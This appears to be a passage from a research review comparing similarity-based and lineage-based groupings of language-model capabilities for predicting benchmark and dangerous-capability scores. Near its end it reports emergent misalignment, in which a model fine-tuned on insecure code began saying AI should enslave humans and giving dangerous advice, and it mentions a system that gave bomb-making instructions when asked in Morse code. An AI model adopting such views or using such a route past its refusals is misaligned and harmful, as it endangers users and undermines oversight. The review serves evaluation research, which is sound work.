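An early example is Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, who found three factors. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which here means predicting the next piece of ordinary text. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, expected to find four abilities familiar from research on people, with a general ability above them. That structure did not fit their data. They ended up with a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the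 variation and one weaker factor combining reading with subject knowledge. Both studies used models that are now far out of date, and later studies have not settled on a number of factors:

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for the number of factors | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then fit | 1, then a general factor plus 1 |
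| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variation | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| *CogBattery* | 54 | Full set, or 12 key scores | Parallel analysis | 2, or 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis, or an information criterion | 1, or 4 |

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies used different tests. The language modelling factor that Burnell and colleagues found depends mainly on four tests, three of which measure how well a model predicts text. A study without such tests couldn't find that factor. The ten benchmarks in the March 2026 analysis of 156 models all measure what developers usually mean by intelligence, and each had a loading above 0.76 on the single factor. That factor explained 75% of the variation, which is good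 evidence that those ten benchmarks overlap but weaker evidence that language models have only one ability.

The grouping also depends on which models are tested. Only 8 of the 29 models in Burnell and colleagues' study were trained to follow instructions. This training was correlated with better reasoning scores (0.44) and worse language modelling scores (−0.50), which helped to separate the two factors. This contrast would disappear in a sample where every model had that training. The reasoning factor also depended heavily on two versions of one OpenAI model, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while the next best model scored 1.04. By a rough calculation from the published scores, those two versions account for about four-fifths of the factor's variation. Removing them could easily have changed which tests seemed to belong together.

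An invented example shows how far a few unusual models can move a correlation:

| Model | Hacking | Virology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 (security specialist) | 80 | 20 |
| 6 (biology specialist) | 20 | 80 |

Across the first four models, the correlation between hacking and virology is 1. Adding the two specialists reduces it to 0.05. A tester who grouped the skills by similarity would then have to separate them, even though the first four models have not changed.

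Near-duplicate models cause a less obvious problem, because a family with fifty members counts fifty times. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and found no accepted definition of a distinct model. Among other steps, they treated two models of the same size as near-duplicates if their names differed by 20 or fewer single-character edits. Names often include the base model, so this crudely accounted for lineage. Their results were much the same with 591, 1,599 or 2,415 models. *CogBattery* handled the problem more directly by repeating its analysis on the averages of 23 model families, and again found two dimensions.

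Zhu got a less reassuring result. Keeping one row for each base model reduced the sample only from 96 to 89, but it raised the first factor's share of the common variation in a three-factor analysis from 74.5% to 90.2%. The evidence still supports one dominant factor, but the split of the remaining variation among the smaller factors appears fragile.

The rule for choosing the number of factors explains much of the rest. Under Kaiser's rule, a factor counts only if it explains more of the total variation than a single test's share, which is 10% with 10 tests but only 2.3% with 44. An ability that explains 5% of the variation would therefore count as a factor with 44 tests but not with 10.

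Parallel analysis is sensitive to the number of models. In Zhu's data, the second factor was worth 0.91 of a test, but random data of the same size could produce one worth 1.57, so parallel analysis rejected it. With thousands of models, chance correlations are much smaller and weaker factors can pass. This probably helps explain why Kearns, with 4,395 models, kept five factors. In Zhu's data, parallel analysis kept one factor, while an information criterion, which weighs each extra factor's improvement in fit against a penalty, selected four.

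Two reasonable standards can give different answers even within a single study. In Ilić and Gignac's study, parallel analysis indicated one factor, but the one-factor model scored 0.81 on a measure of fit for which they wanted at least 0.95. Their final model, with a second factor and three extra links between pairs of tests, scored 0.98. They built it after seeing how the simpler models failed, so it needs to be confirmed on new data.

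### Groups that reappear

The number of factors alone is a poor measure of stability. Two studies could each find three factors but put different tests in them. Or one could find three factors and the other eight, yet both could agree on whether most pairs of tests belong together. A safety list depends on particular groups reappearing across studies.

Some groupings last when models and tests change. Burnell and colleagues found that summarizing news articles belonged with answering questions about a document, and Maimon and colleagues found the same with different models and largely different tests. Burnell and colleagues also put HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, on a different factor from school mathematics. Ilić and Gignac found a similar separation, although they had expected the two to measure the same kind of reasoning. HellaSwag had a correlation of only 0.58 with the mathematics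 problems, compared with 0.95 with a test of resolving ambiguous sentences.

Other groups did not reappear. The earlier study grouped mathematics with answering questions without repeating popular misconceptions. Maimon and colleagues put the two on separate factors, but they used a version of the misconceptions test in which models write their own answers, so it may have measured something different. None of these groups concerns a dangerous capability, and a few matches picked out after the fact can't replace a planned comparison.

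When two studies use the same tests, researchers can compare their factors with Tucker's coefficient of congruence. If x and y are the loadings of the same tests in the two studies, the coefficient is

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²).

Suppose a factor has loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 on four tests. If a second study finds 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the coefficient is 0.99, and by convention anything above 0.95 counts as the same factor. If the second study instead finds 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, the coefficient is 0.62, which is too low for even a fair match.

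*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) used this measure on 19 traits. The researchers made 73 to 89 variants of each of three models, by prompting or further training, and ran a separate factor analysis for each model. Three factors replicated across all three models. Comparing factors across models is the right kind of test, but the traits were tendencies, not capabilities, and two of the three models were a Qwen model and its base version. The number of factors also depended on the sample. Parallel analysis supported three or four factors with all the variants, but only one or two with a subset of 14 to 18 per model.

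A large general factor reappears more reliably than any other result. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), for example, it accounts for almost 70% of the variation, although parallel analysis allowed up to three factors. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variation in 83 models' scores across six areas of creative work. It explained 81.4% with one area left out, and it still appeared when the analysis was repeated 500 times with only 60 of the models.

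A single general factor is stable partly because it makes so few distinctions. A safety list with the single heading "capable models" would rarely need to change after a new test. The finer groups that would help testers choose what to test change most between studies. In an exploratory analysis with three factors, Zhu found that the loading of one test of software tool use could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.78, so the test might belong firmly in its group or hardly at all.

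### What would unsettle a grouping by origin

New tests and models can't change how a developer trained an old model. If the first four models in the invented table learned hacking and virology from separate data, that remains true after the specialists are added to it. The sampling problems that affect factor analysis therefore don't affect the facts behind a grouping by origin, although what people know about those facts can still change.

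The simplest case is a correction to the record of how models are related. Tang and colleagues, for example, found that supposedly independent Pythia models shared their starting weights. Suppose a tester had concluded that two skills share an origin because both improved in several models that seemed to be trained independently. If those models turn out to have a common parent, the tester has one piece of evidence instead of several, and may have to withdraw the group. Withdrawing it would change which skills are grouped together, but not the definition of the group, "skills that come from the same training".

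New training methods are a more serious problem for grouping by origin, because they change the origins. Suppose one generation of models learns hacking mostly from security manuals, and the next learns it mostly by practising on simulated networks. In the older models, hacking shares an origin with writing deceptive emails, which the manuals also describe. In the newer ones, it may share an origin with other skills that models learn through long practice, such as running experiments. A list organized by training history would have to move hacking or split it into two entries, even if a test of hacking worked equally well on both generations.

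A grouping of AI capabilities that was correct for last year's models may be wrong for this year's, because developers keep adding to the history of those capabilities. Biologists face this problem less when they classify birds. The history of birds has already happened, so better evidence should gradually bring their evolutionary tree closer to the truth.

A grouping by mechanism could change because the models change or because researchers revise their account of the same model. Xu found that different attention heads mattered most for the same simple task in three small models, so a group based on one model's components may not carry over to the next. Rai and colleagues showed that what looks like one circuit can contain two mechanisms, and better methods will presumably split some groups and join others. A tester could make the groups more stable by describing mechanisms more broadly,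 for instance as "working out what a program does" instead of as a set of attention heads. But a broad description can put different mechanisms together, much as a single general factor puts different abilities together.

### The comparison that would settle it

Nobody seems to have compared how stable similarity and origin groupings are for the same AI capabilities. The published factor studies test only similarity, and most studies of mechanisms use one set of tasks and don't test whether the groups stay the same on a new set. A direct comparison would need models from many families with known training histories, and at least two separate tests of each capability.

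The researchers would divide the tests into two sets, each covering every capability. They would group the capabilities by similarity twice, once with the scores from each set. To group them by training history, they would train versions of a model with and without particular sources of data, then group the capabilities whose scores rose or fell together, again separately for each set. To group them by mechanism, they could do the same by disabling internal components. They could then measure how closely the two groupings from each approach agree.

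One simple measure counts the pairs of capabilities that are together in both groupings or apart in both. Six capabilities make 15 pairs. If they form two groups of three, moving one capability to the other group changes five pairs and leaves 10 the same. The researchers would have to subtract the agreement expected by chance and require the same number of groups from every approach. Otherwise, the approach that found the fewest groups might score highest for that reason alone.

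The researchers would next change the models while keeping the tests the same, dividing the models by family so that closely related ones stay together. Comparing older and newer models would show whether changes in training had altered the capability groups. The researchers should also set their scoring rules in advance and publish the data, to avoid repeating the argument over Mickevich's figures.

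Academics could probably run such a study on small open models and harmless skills, such as those tested by programming and chemistry exams. Only the largest developers could extend it to dangerous capabilities in their strongest models, because they have the private tests and the training records. Retraining those models for every source of data would be far too expensive, so the developers would have to use smaller versions or compare copies saved at different stages of training.

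## Which grouping better predicts a new model's scores?

Developers often want to estimate how a new model will score on a familiar set of tests before paying to run them all. They can base the estimate on the scores of models that behave like the new one, or of models that share its origin, such as its parents. Several studies have tried one or both approaches. These studies group models, not capabilities, so they offer only indirect evidence about how to group dangerous capabilities.

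To find models similar to a new one, a tester has to run the new model at least briefly. Someone who knows its parents can predict its scores before it exists, which helps a developer decide whether to merge two models. But this works only if somebody has tested the parents, because origin just determines which models' scores to use.

### Prompts as genes, completions as alleles

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) borrows a method from population genetics. Geneticists compare two populations by how often each variant of a gene, called an allele, occurs in them. A language model resembles a population in that it gives many possible continuations of a text, each with its own probability. PhyloLM treats a prompt as a gene and the model's completions as alleles.

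Yax and colleagues cut off 128 lines of mathematical text partway through and had each model complete every line 32 times. A good prompt is one that models may complete differently, unlike "May the force be with", which nearly every model completes in the same way. The researchers compared only the first four characters of the completions because models split words into different pieces. The method takes 4,096 short queries per model and costs about a tenth as much as running MMLU, a popular exam-style benchmark. They also repeated the analysis with lines of computer code.

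A formula due to the geneticist Masatoshi Nei then gives the similarity of two models:

S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²).

P₁ and P₂ are the shares of the two models' runs that produced a given completion, and each sum covers every completion of every prompt. S is 1 if the models produce the same completions in the same proportions, and 0 if they have none in common. The distance between the models is −log S.

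Suppose there is only one prompt, "I". Model A continues it with "like" 80% of the time and "prefer" 20%. The split is 60% and 40% for model B, and 10% and 90% for model C. For A and B, the similarity is (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) / √(0.68 × 0.52) = 0.94, so the distance is 0.06. For A and C, the similarity is 0.35 and the distance is 1.06.

The last step is to build a tree from the distances. Yax and colleagues used neighbour joining, a standard method in genetics. Unlike simple clustering, it allows for lineages that change at different rates.

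The study applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. For five descendants of Mistral 7B whose history is documented, the tree from the mathematical prompts matched the true one, while the tree from the code prompts had the right branches but the wrong root. Across all the models, most families formed clusters. The main exceptions were OPT, Pythia and Falcon, which were mixed together. These families don't share weights, but their developers trained at least some of the models on versions of the same large collection of web pages. The method therefore picks up shared data as well as descent.

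Biologists' trees also assume that the ancestors are extinct. But the sample includes both Mistral 7B and models made from it, and neighbour joining puts Mistral 7B at the tip of a branch, although it belongs at a fork.

### What PhyloLM can predict

Yax and colleagues next used the similarities to predict the open models' scores on six benchmarks. They compressed each model's similarities to the other models into 15 numbers, fitted a regression to the scores of all the families but one, and predicted the scores of the family they had left out. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.68 with the true scores across the six benchmarks and two sets of prompts. The average within single families was 0.64, so the method could also distinguish stronger models from weaker ones in the same family.

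PhyloLM gives no special support to grouping by descent, despite its name. It infers descent from similar outputs, as Bruckner did with answers about random numbers, and the regression uses those similarities directly, without the tree. When a whole family is left out, the regression has no scores from close relatives, so its predictions depend on how much the new model resembles models from other families.

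The result is better evidence for grouping by similarity, though general ability may explain much of it. Strong models probably complete mathematical text and code in similar ways because they more often complete them correctly. The 15 numbers would then partly measure general ability. The sample is also dated, since much of it is GPT-3, Llama 2 and their contemporaries.

### Predicting a model from its parents

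In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) collected the results of 2,934 open models on about 21,000 questions from six benchmarks. For each fine-tuned or merged model, they looked up the parents its creators had listed instead of inferring its lineage.

Their simplest method averages the results of a model's relatives. If only one of a merged model's two parents answered a question correctly, the method predicts that the merged model has a 50% chance of doing the same.

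Their main method combines lineage with matrix factorization, a technique that online shops use to recommend products. It gives each model and each question a short list of numbers, called a vector, and predicts the chance of a correct answer from the product of the two:

chance of success = σ(*m* · *x*),

where *m* is the model's vector, *x* is the question's vector, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If *m* is (1, 0.5) and *x* is (2, −1), the product is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5, and the predicted chance is 82%. A computer adjusts all the vectors until the predictions fit the known answers. Models that succeed on the same questions end up with similar vectors, so this part of the method groups models by similarity.

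Tamura and colleagues added a penalty for each parent and child whose vectors differ:

penalty = λ × (squared distance between the two vectors).

The weight λ determines how strongly the method pulls the vectors of related models together. Suppose a developer merges two models, with vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.9), and nobody has tested the merged model. The total penalty is smallest when the new model's vector is halfway between its parents', at (0.8, 0.7). For the same question, the product is 0.9 and the predicted chance is 71%. Since a parent's vector summarizes its results on many questions, one lucky answer affects this prediction less than it affects a simple average. A second penalty keeps the vectors of similarly worded questions close together.

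For comparison, they also trained a neural network that used basic features of each model, such as its size and architecture. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the models' actual overall scores:

| Method | Models made from Qwen 2.5-7B | Mixed set of models |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage combined with score patterns | 0.719 | 0.579 |
| Average of relatives | 0.367 | 0.523 |
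| Model features | 0.460 | 0.256 |

The combined method did best in both experiments, but the first had only 18 test models. A rough 95% interval for its 0.719 runs from 0.38 to 0.89, and the interval for the 0.460 runs from about zero to 0.76. The feature-based method was also at a disadvantage because all the Qwen models have the same size and architecture, so the only feature that distinguished them was whether their creators had fine-tuned or merged them.

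The second experiment had 200 test models, enough to show that both methods using lineage beat the one using features. The gap between 0.579 and 0.523 is too small to show that adding score patterns helped. The penalty works in both directions, so the combined method could predict a base model's scores partly from models later made from it. A developer wouldn't have this possible advantage with a new model, because it would have no descendants yet.

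In the Qwen experiment, averaging relatives' scores predicted some skills better than others. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, averaging gave a correlation of only 0.175, while the combined method reached 0.702. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, averaging did better, with 0.612 to the combined method's 0.208. Tamura and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning and merging greatly change how well a model follows instructions but have less effect on specialized knowledge and complex reasoning. That explanation is plausible because developers often fine-tune models to follow instructions.

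### Whether lineage or score patterns did the work

The fairest test of lineage would compare the combined method with and without the lineage penalty. Tamura and colleagues report in their introduction that lineage raised the correlation by up to 7–10 percentage points on some benchmarks, compared with standard matrix factorization. But neither experiment includes a result for standard matrix factorization, and their appendix doesn't include a run without the penalty (λ = 0).

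The appendix reports how well the method ranked correct answers above incorrect ones at different values of λ, the penalty's weight. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score stayed at about 0.62–0.63 as λ rose from a billionth to a thousandth. The paper presents this as a sign that lineage is a robust guide. The stable score could equally mean that lineage hardly matters, since a penalty with a weight of a billionth has almost no effect.

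Even that reading is uncertain. If a model has no answers of its own, a very weak pull towards its parents may alone determine its vector. The measure depends only on the order of the predictions, so a small movement in the right direction might be enough to improve the result.

It is also unclear how much the predictions used the new models' own answers. Tamura and colleagues describe the test models as unseen during training, but they advise developers to run a new model on 50 to 100 questions before predicting the rest. If the test models had already answered some questions, similarity could account for most of the combined method's success. The study is good evidence that parents' scores are useful, but it doesn't show how much they add once a tester has some of the new model's answers.

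### What family adds to size and data

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance, mainly from its number of parameters and the amount of training text. They work well within one family of models but less well across families, because some developers get better performance from the same model size and data. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this by giving each family its own starting level on a few underlying skills. It assumes that extra size and data improve those skills at the same rate in every family.

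Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, developed the idea into a full statistical model. A language model's level on each skill is

skill = family effect + effect of size and data.

The family effect covers everything that models in a family share apart from size and amount of training data, such as the quality of the training text. Suppose models with 70 billion parameters typically score 60 on a test, and a smaller model in the family scored 10 points above the typical score for its size. If we ignore the curve in the real formula, the family's 70-billion-parameter model should score about 70.

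Cai and colleagues modeled the skills as four latent factors, covering mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning. So their method groups models by origin and tests by similarity, and needs both groupings to make a prediction.

They fitted it to 12 benchmarks and 285 models. For ten test models, they compared several methods by their average error, with and without a family effect. The table gives the errors in percentage points for the simplest pair of methods, which use only the total amount of computation in training:

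| Benchmark | Computation only | Computation and family |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 19.7 | 6.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 22.7 | 4.1 |
| Reasoning about stories (MuSR) | 25.6 | 4.3 |
| Everyday common sense (HellaSwag) | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Hard mathematics (MATH) | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| All twelve benchmarks | 14.2 | 4.8 |

Adding family cut the average error by about two thirds, although it didn't help with hard mathematics. Part of the improvement probably comes from correcting a crude formula. Using size and training text separately lowered the average error to 11.0 points even without family, and adding family lowered it further to 6.1. Cai and colleagues' own method had an error of 7.1 points, slightly worse than the simpler methods with a family effect, but it also estimates skills and gives a range for each prediction.

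The method estimates the family effect from relatives' scores, so the effect doesn't reflect origin alone. Cai and colleagues write in one place that they kept smaller versions of the test models in the data, and in another that they excluded the test models' families. The first seems more likely to be right, since estimating a family effect requires some scores from the family. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their method, which usually needs results from at least one member of the family. They also found that on some benchmarks, a version with the same starting level for every family did nearly as well.

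The large improvement on instruction following seems to contradict Tamura and colleagues, who found that a model's relatives predict that skill poorly. The results probably differ because the two studies define relatives differently. Cai and colleagues put a fine-tuned model in a different family from its base model, so the closest relative of a large Llama 3 chat model is a small Llama 3 chat model, which had similar fine-tuning but has different weights. Tamura and colleagues' relatives include the base model, which has closely related weights but may not have had such fine-tuning. A shared training method therefore seems to matter more for instruction following than inherited weights.

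In a grouping by origin, "same family" can mean descent from the same weights or training by the same recipe. A tester who uses the wrong meaning could make much worse predictions.

### How quickly a model's own answers take over

Knowing where a model came from is most useful before anyone has tested it. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) estimated how much such background information helps by giving Claude an AI system's name, a few public facts about it and some sample questions from a benchmark, then asking it to predict the system's accuracy. On seven benchmarks, the predictions explained between 50% and 89% of the differences in actual accuracy between systems.

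Claude's estimates were only about as accurate as those from marking a system's answers to four to eight questions. Claude may also have remembered more about the systems than which families they belonged to, because all the systems and benchmarks came out before its training ended. For newer benchmarks, its estimates without sample questions ranked systems little better than their release dates did.

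With more answers from the new model, a tester can predict its scores without data from related models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) predicted models' full benchmark scores from their results on a tenth of the questions. It then repeated the test leaving out one whole family at a time, including Qwen, Llama and Google's models, so the methods could learn only from other families' answers to the same questions. The best method had a typical error of about 1.9 percentage points.

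On ordinary benchmarks, lineage seems to be a good substitute for testing when a new model can't be tested, and similarity seems to be a better guide once a tester has a reasonable number of the model's answers. For dangerous capabilities, the number of results available depends on the kind of test. Marking a few hundred multiple-choice questions about biology is cheap, but a laboratory study with human volunteers is expensive and produces few results, so a parent model's result could remain useful for longer.

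Testers of dangerous capabilities also need to know whether a score crosses a threshold, and predictions that correlate highly with the true scores can still get this wrong. If a method predicts hacking scores of 40, 50 and 60 for three new models whose true scores are 60, 70 and 80, the correlation is 1. But if the threshold is 65, the method misses both models that exceed it. The average errors that Cai and colleagues report are more useful for this purpose than the correlations in the other studies.

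### From models back to capabilities

To learn which capabilities belong together, a researcher has to check which scores change together from parent to child. Predicting that a model will score like its parent doesn't show this.

An invented example shows the kind of comparison this would take:

| Change from parent to child | Hacking | Planning | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child 1 | +20 | +18 | 0 |
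| Child 2 | −5 | −6 | +1 |
| Child 3 | +2 | +1 | +15 |

Hacking and planning scores rise and fall together here, while virology scores change separately. Subtracting the parent's scores removes the ability the child inherited, so the pattern can't arise just because some base models are better than others at everything. Tamura and colleagues' data include nearly 1,800 fine-tuned or merged models, which should be enough to do this analysis for ordinary benchmarks, but they didn't report one.

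These results suggest that one way to divide capabilities is into those that a model mostly gets from its base and those that later training changes a lot. In the Qwen experiment, specialized knowledge seemed to belong to the first group and instruction following to the second. The mixed set supports this division less, because the differences between capabilities were much smaller. Averaging relatives' scores there gave correlations of 0.373 on instruction following, 0.379 on reasoning about stories and 0.480 on graduate-level science.

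OpenAI usually exempts models fine-tuned from one below its High threshold. If the division holds for dangerous capabilities, with knowledge of dangerous viruses coming mostly from pretraining and skill at long hacking operations mostly from later training, the exemption would be safer for virus knowledge than for hacking.

Cai and colleagues come closer to grouping capabilities. They estimated how a model family's effects on different skills were related, after accounting for size and data. Families that were unusually good at logical reasoning also tended to be good at mathematics and common sense, with correlations above 0.5. Size and data can't easily explain this, so it may reflect something in how developers train their models. The correlations don't show whether the skills depend on the same training data or whether good developers do well at several separate things.

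The scaling studies also provide some evidence on whether grouping tests by similarity improves predictions. Maia Polo and colleagues found that predicting benchmarks through a few shared skills was about as accurate as, or more accurate than, predicting each benchmark separately. In Cai and colleagues' later comparison, the same approach had an average error of 5.9 points with three skills, against 6.1 for separate predictions. With two, four or five skills, the error was between 6.7 and 11.7 points. Similarity groups can therefore summarize the scores without losing much accuracy, but only with the right number of groups, which a tester might not know in advance.

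None of these benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, and most of the models are far weaker than the ones developers now worry about. The newest and strongest models are also the hardest to predict from parents, because a model from a new pretraining run has none. The developer can train small versions by the same recipe and extrapolate from their scores, as Cai and colleagues' method would allow. But if the small versions all score close to zero on a hacking test, their scores are little help in predicting how well the large one will do.

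## Which grouping warns of capabilities not yet seen?

Developers can predict a new model's score on a test only if earlier models have taken the test and some did well. The capabilities that worry developers most may not meet these conditions, because nobody has tested for them or no model has been good enough to show them.

### Three kinds of unseen capability

A known skill can appear at a higher level. For example, earlier models might have broken into single computers, and a new one might take over a whole corporate network. An untested skill is one that models may already have but nobody has checked for. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. A new skill is one that no model has yet had. An example might be running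 a successful fraud for a year without human help.

An evaluator can predict a higher level of a known skill by extrapolating from weaker models' scores. For an untested skill, the evaluator has only scores on other tests. Grouping by similarity can't place a skill that no model has yet, because every model would score zero on a test of it. The test's correlation with any other test would then be undefined, since calculating a correlation involves dividing by the spread of the scores, which is zero. Grouping by origin can place such a skill, but only if somebody works out beforehand which training or mechanism it would need, and nobody can check that guess until a model acquires the skill.

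Researchers can test predictions about a higher level of skill, or about an untested skill, by holding back results they already have. They have no such results for a new skill, so the published evidence is weakest where a warning would be most valuable.

### Predicting strong models from weak ones

For each of 19 reasoning tasks, Kearns predicted the top 20% of scores from the lowest 80% and from models' scores on the other 18 tasks. Kearns used the scores on the other tasks to estimate the models' capabilities, and the lowest 80% to estimate how performance on the remaining task depended on those capabilities. An evaluator who has seen only weaker models attempt a task is in a similar position.

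The table gives the average squared error for three methods, on a transformed scale that allows for lucky guesses:

| Method | Lowest 80% (used for fitting) | Top 20% (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent factors, with model size included | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |

The two methods that used scores on other tasks, latent factors and principal components, had less than half the error of the method that used only size. The difference between these two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single task, using an account of a person's day to work out when they were free.

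The errors also varied between tasks. With latent factors, the error was 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins but 5.88 for the timetable puzzles. The timetable puzzles depend heavily on a factor that Kearns found mostly in the largest models, which suggests that extrapolation works worst for skills that only the strongest models have. However, tracking objects as people swap them depends on the same factor, and the error for that task was only 1.21.

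Kearns divided the models by score instead of by release date, so the top 20% may have had much the same training as the rest. A real evaluator has to predict the capabilities of models that don't exist yet, and their developers may train them differently.

### When developers change how they train

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether the way models solve easy problems shows how they would do on hard ones. A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so scores no longer separate them. A language model compared two models' correct solutions to the same easy problem and chose the one it judged to come from the more capable model. The researchers converted these choices into predictions using models from the previous half-year, whose ability on hard problems they knew, and tested the predictions in order of release date.

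This worked well for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. Across science, mathematics, programming and hacking, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 when assuming that each new model would match the previous half-year's average. For hacking alone, the figures were 0.26 and 1.39. The error did not grow as new models pulled further ahead of the old ones. This is unusually direct evidence that similarity can predict a higher level of a dangerous capability, although the hacking tests were self-contained puzzles.

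The method failed badly on mathematics in early 2025, when the sample first included reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models released in that half-year, compared with 0.24 for the three conventional ones. The predictions for the reasoning models were between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low, while the best model of early 2025 was only about 1.5 units ahead of the best model of late 2024. A cruder method, which used simple features such as the length of a solution, had an average error of 578 across all eight models, presumably because reasoning models write much more.

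A change in training is the most plausible explanation, because the same judges did well on conventional models from the same months. The error on mathematics fell to 0.27 in the next half-year, when the comparison models included reasoning models. The unfamiliar look of the solutions doesn't seem to explain the whole failure, because hiding the reasoning from the judges reduced the error only to 3.37, still far above 0.24. With only five models, even that reduction could be due to chance.

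But the judges were conventional models from late 2024, and may not have been good enough at mathematics to recognize better work. The judges and the comparison models changed at the same time, so the study can't separate this explanation from the change in training. The method also failed to beat the simple assumption on mathematics in early 2024 and early 2026, when there was no comparable change. In science, it still beat the simple assumption in early 2025, with an error of 0.65 against 1.16.

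A tester who grouped models by training history would have put the five reasoning models in a separate group and had a reason to distrust the prediction. The tester would still have had to test those models to learn how much better they were at mathematics.

### Predicting a skill from tests of other skills

In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined whether a list of skills carries over to unfamiliar tests. They had a language model name the skills needed for each of 9,523 questions from five benchmarks, then grouped the 13,276 different names into 100 clusters by meaning. The clusters therefore group questions by the skills they seem to require, not by how models score on them. When three people checked a sample, a majority agreed with 84% of the assignments.

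The team used the answers of 3,811 models to estimate how well each model had mastered each skill. The predicted chance of a correct answer is higher the more the model's mastery of the required skills exceeds the question's difficulty. The team evaluated these predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The AUC was 0.72 on new questions from the same five benchmarks, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

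The team then fitted the method to three benchmarks, which covered mathematics, graduate-level science and a mixture of reasoning tasks, and tried it on the other two. The AUC fell to 0.469, slightly worse than guessing. Arda and colleagues don't give this figure for each benchmark separately, but they report how often the method could pick a model that answers a given question correctly:

| Unfamiliar benchmark | Random model | Model chosen by skills | Strongest model every time |
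|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about stories (MuSR) | 41.5% | 47.0% | 46.7% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 43.7% | 41.0% | 73.1% |

The paper describes the transfer to MuSR as intact, since MuSR's skills overlap with those in the reasoning tasks, but this overstates the result. The method beat always using the strongest model by 0.3 points, or about two questions out of 756. General ability carried over to MuSR, but the 100 skills added almost nothing.

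On IFEval, choosing by skills was no better than choosing at random. Part of the reason is that 15 of the 100 skills never appeared in the three benchmarks used for fitting, and 23% of the IFEval questions needed at least one of them. But the other 77% needed only skills that appeared in those benchmarks, so missing skills can't be the whole explanation.

Models can also be grouped by training history. Arda and colleagues compared 81 base models with versions trained further to follow instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the further training raised estimated mastery of IFEval skills by 0.126 on average, but in most families it left mathematics and science roughly unchanged or slightly worse. A tester could therefore learn little from a model's mathematics and science scores about whether it had received this training, which matters a great deal on IFEval. The lineage study by Tamura and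 colleagues likewise found that relatives' scores alone poorly predicted instruction following in models made from Qwen. A tester who knew which models had received the training could probably have beaten the random choice.

Hacking ability was easier to predict from programming than from science or mathematics. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* also used solutions in one subject to predict ability in another. The error in predicting hacking ability was 0.26 from hacking solutions, 0.33 from programming, 0.94 from science and 1.16 from mathematics. Predictions from science and mathematics were not reliably better than the simple assumption, which had an error of 1.39. Programming can therefore warn of hacking ability in a new model that nobody has tested for hacking. But the conversion required earlier models' hacking scores, so it couldn't have been done for a skill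 that nobody had ever tested. It is also unclear whether programming predicts hacking because the subjects are related or because both involve using tools over many steps.

Some skills rarely appear in a model without a particular other skill, which could then serve as an early warning. Among the models that Arda and colleagues studied, 55 had mastered the mathematics of dice rolls, and 52 of those had also mastered the rules of divisibility. Of the 167 models that had mastered divisibility, 31% had also mastered dice rolls, compared with about 0.1% of the models that had not mastered divisibility. If hacking had a precursor like this, evaluators could use it to decide when to start expensive tests.

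These links often differ between model families. When the team searched for them separately in five families, any two had only 9% to 31% of their combined links in common. A precursor that works for Llama models may therefore fail for Qwen models. The links also don't show that a model has to learn one skill before the other.

### When narrow training has broad effects

The best-known case of known training causing unexpected change is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also started to say that AI should enslave humans and to give dangerous advice in reply to harmless questions. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers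 were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. On a broader set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

The effect also occurs without training on code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes models fine-tuned on reckless advice about extreme sports, and 90% of their misaligned answers were not about sport.

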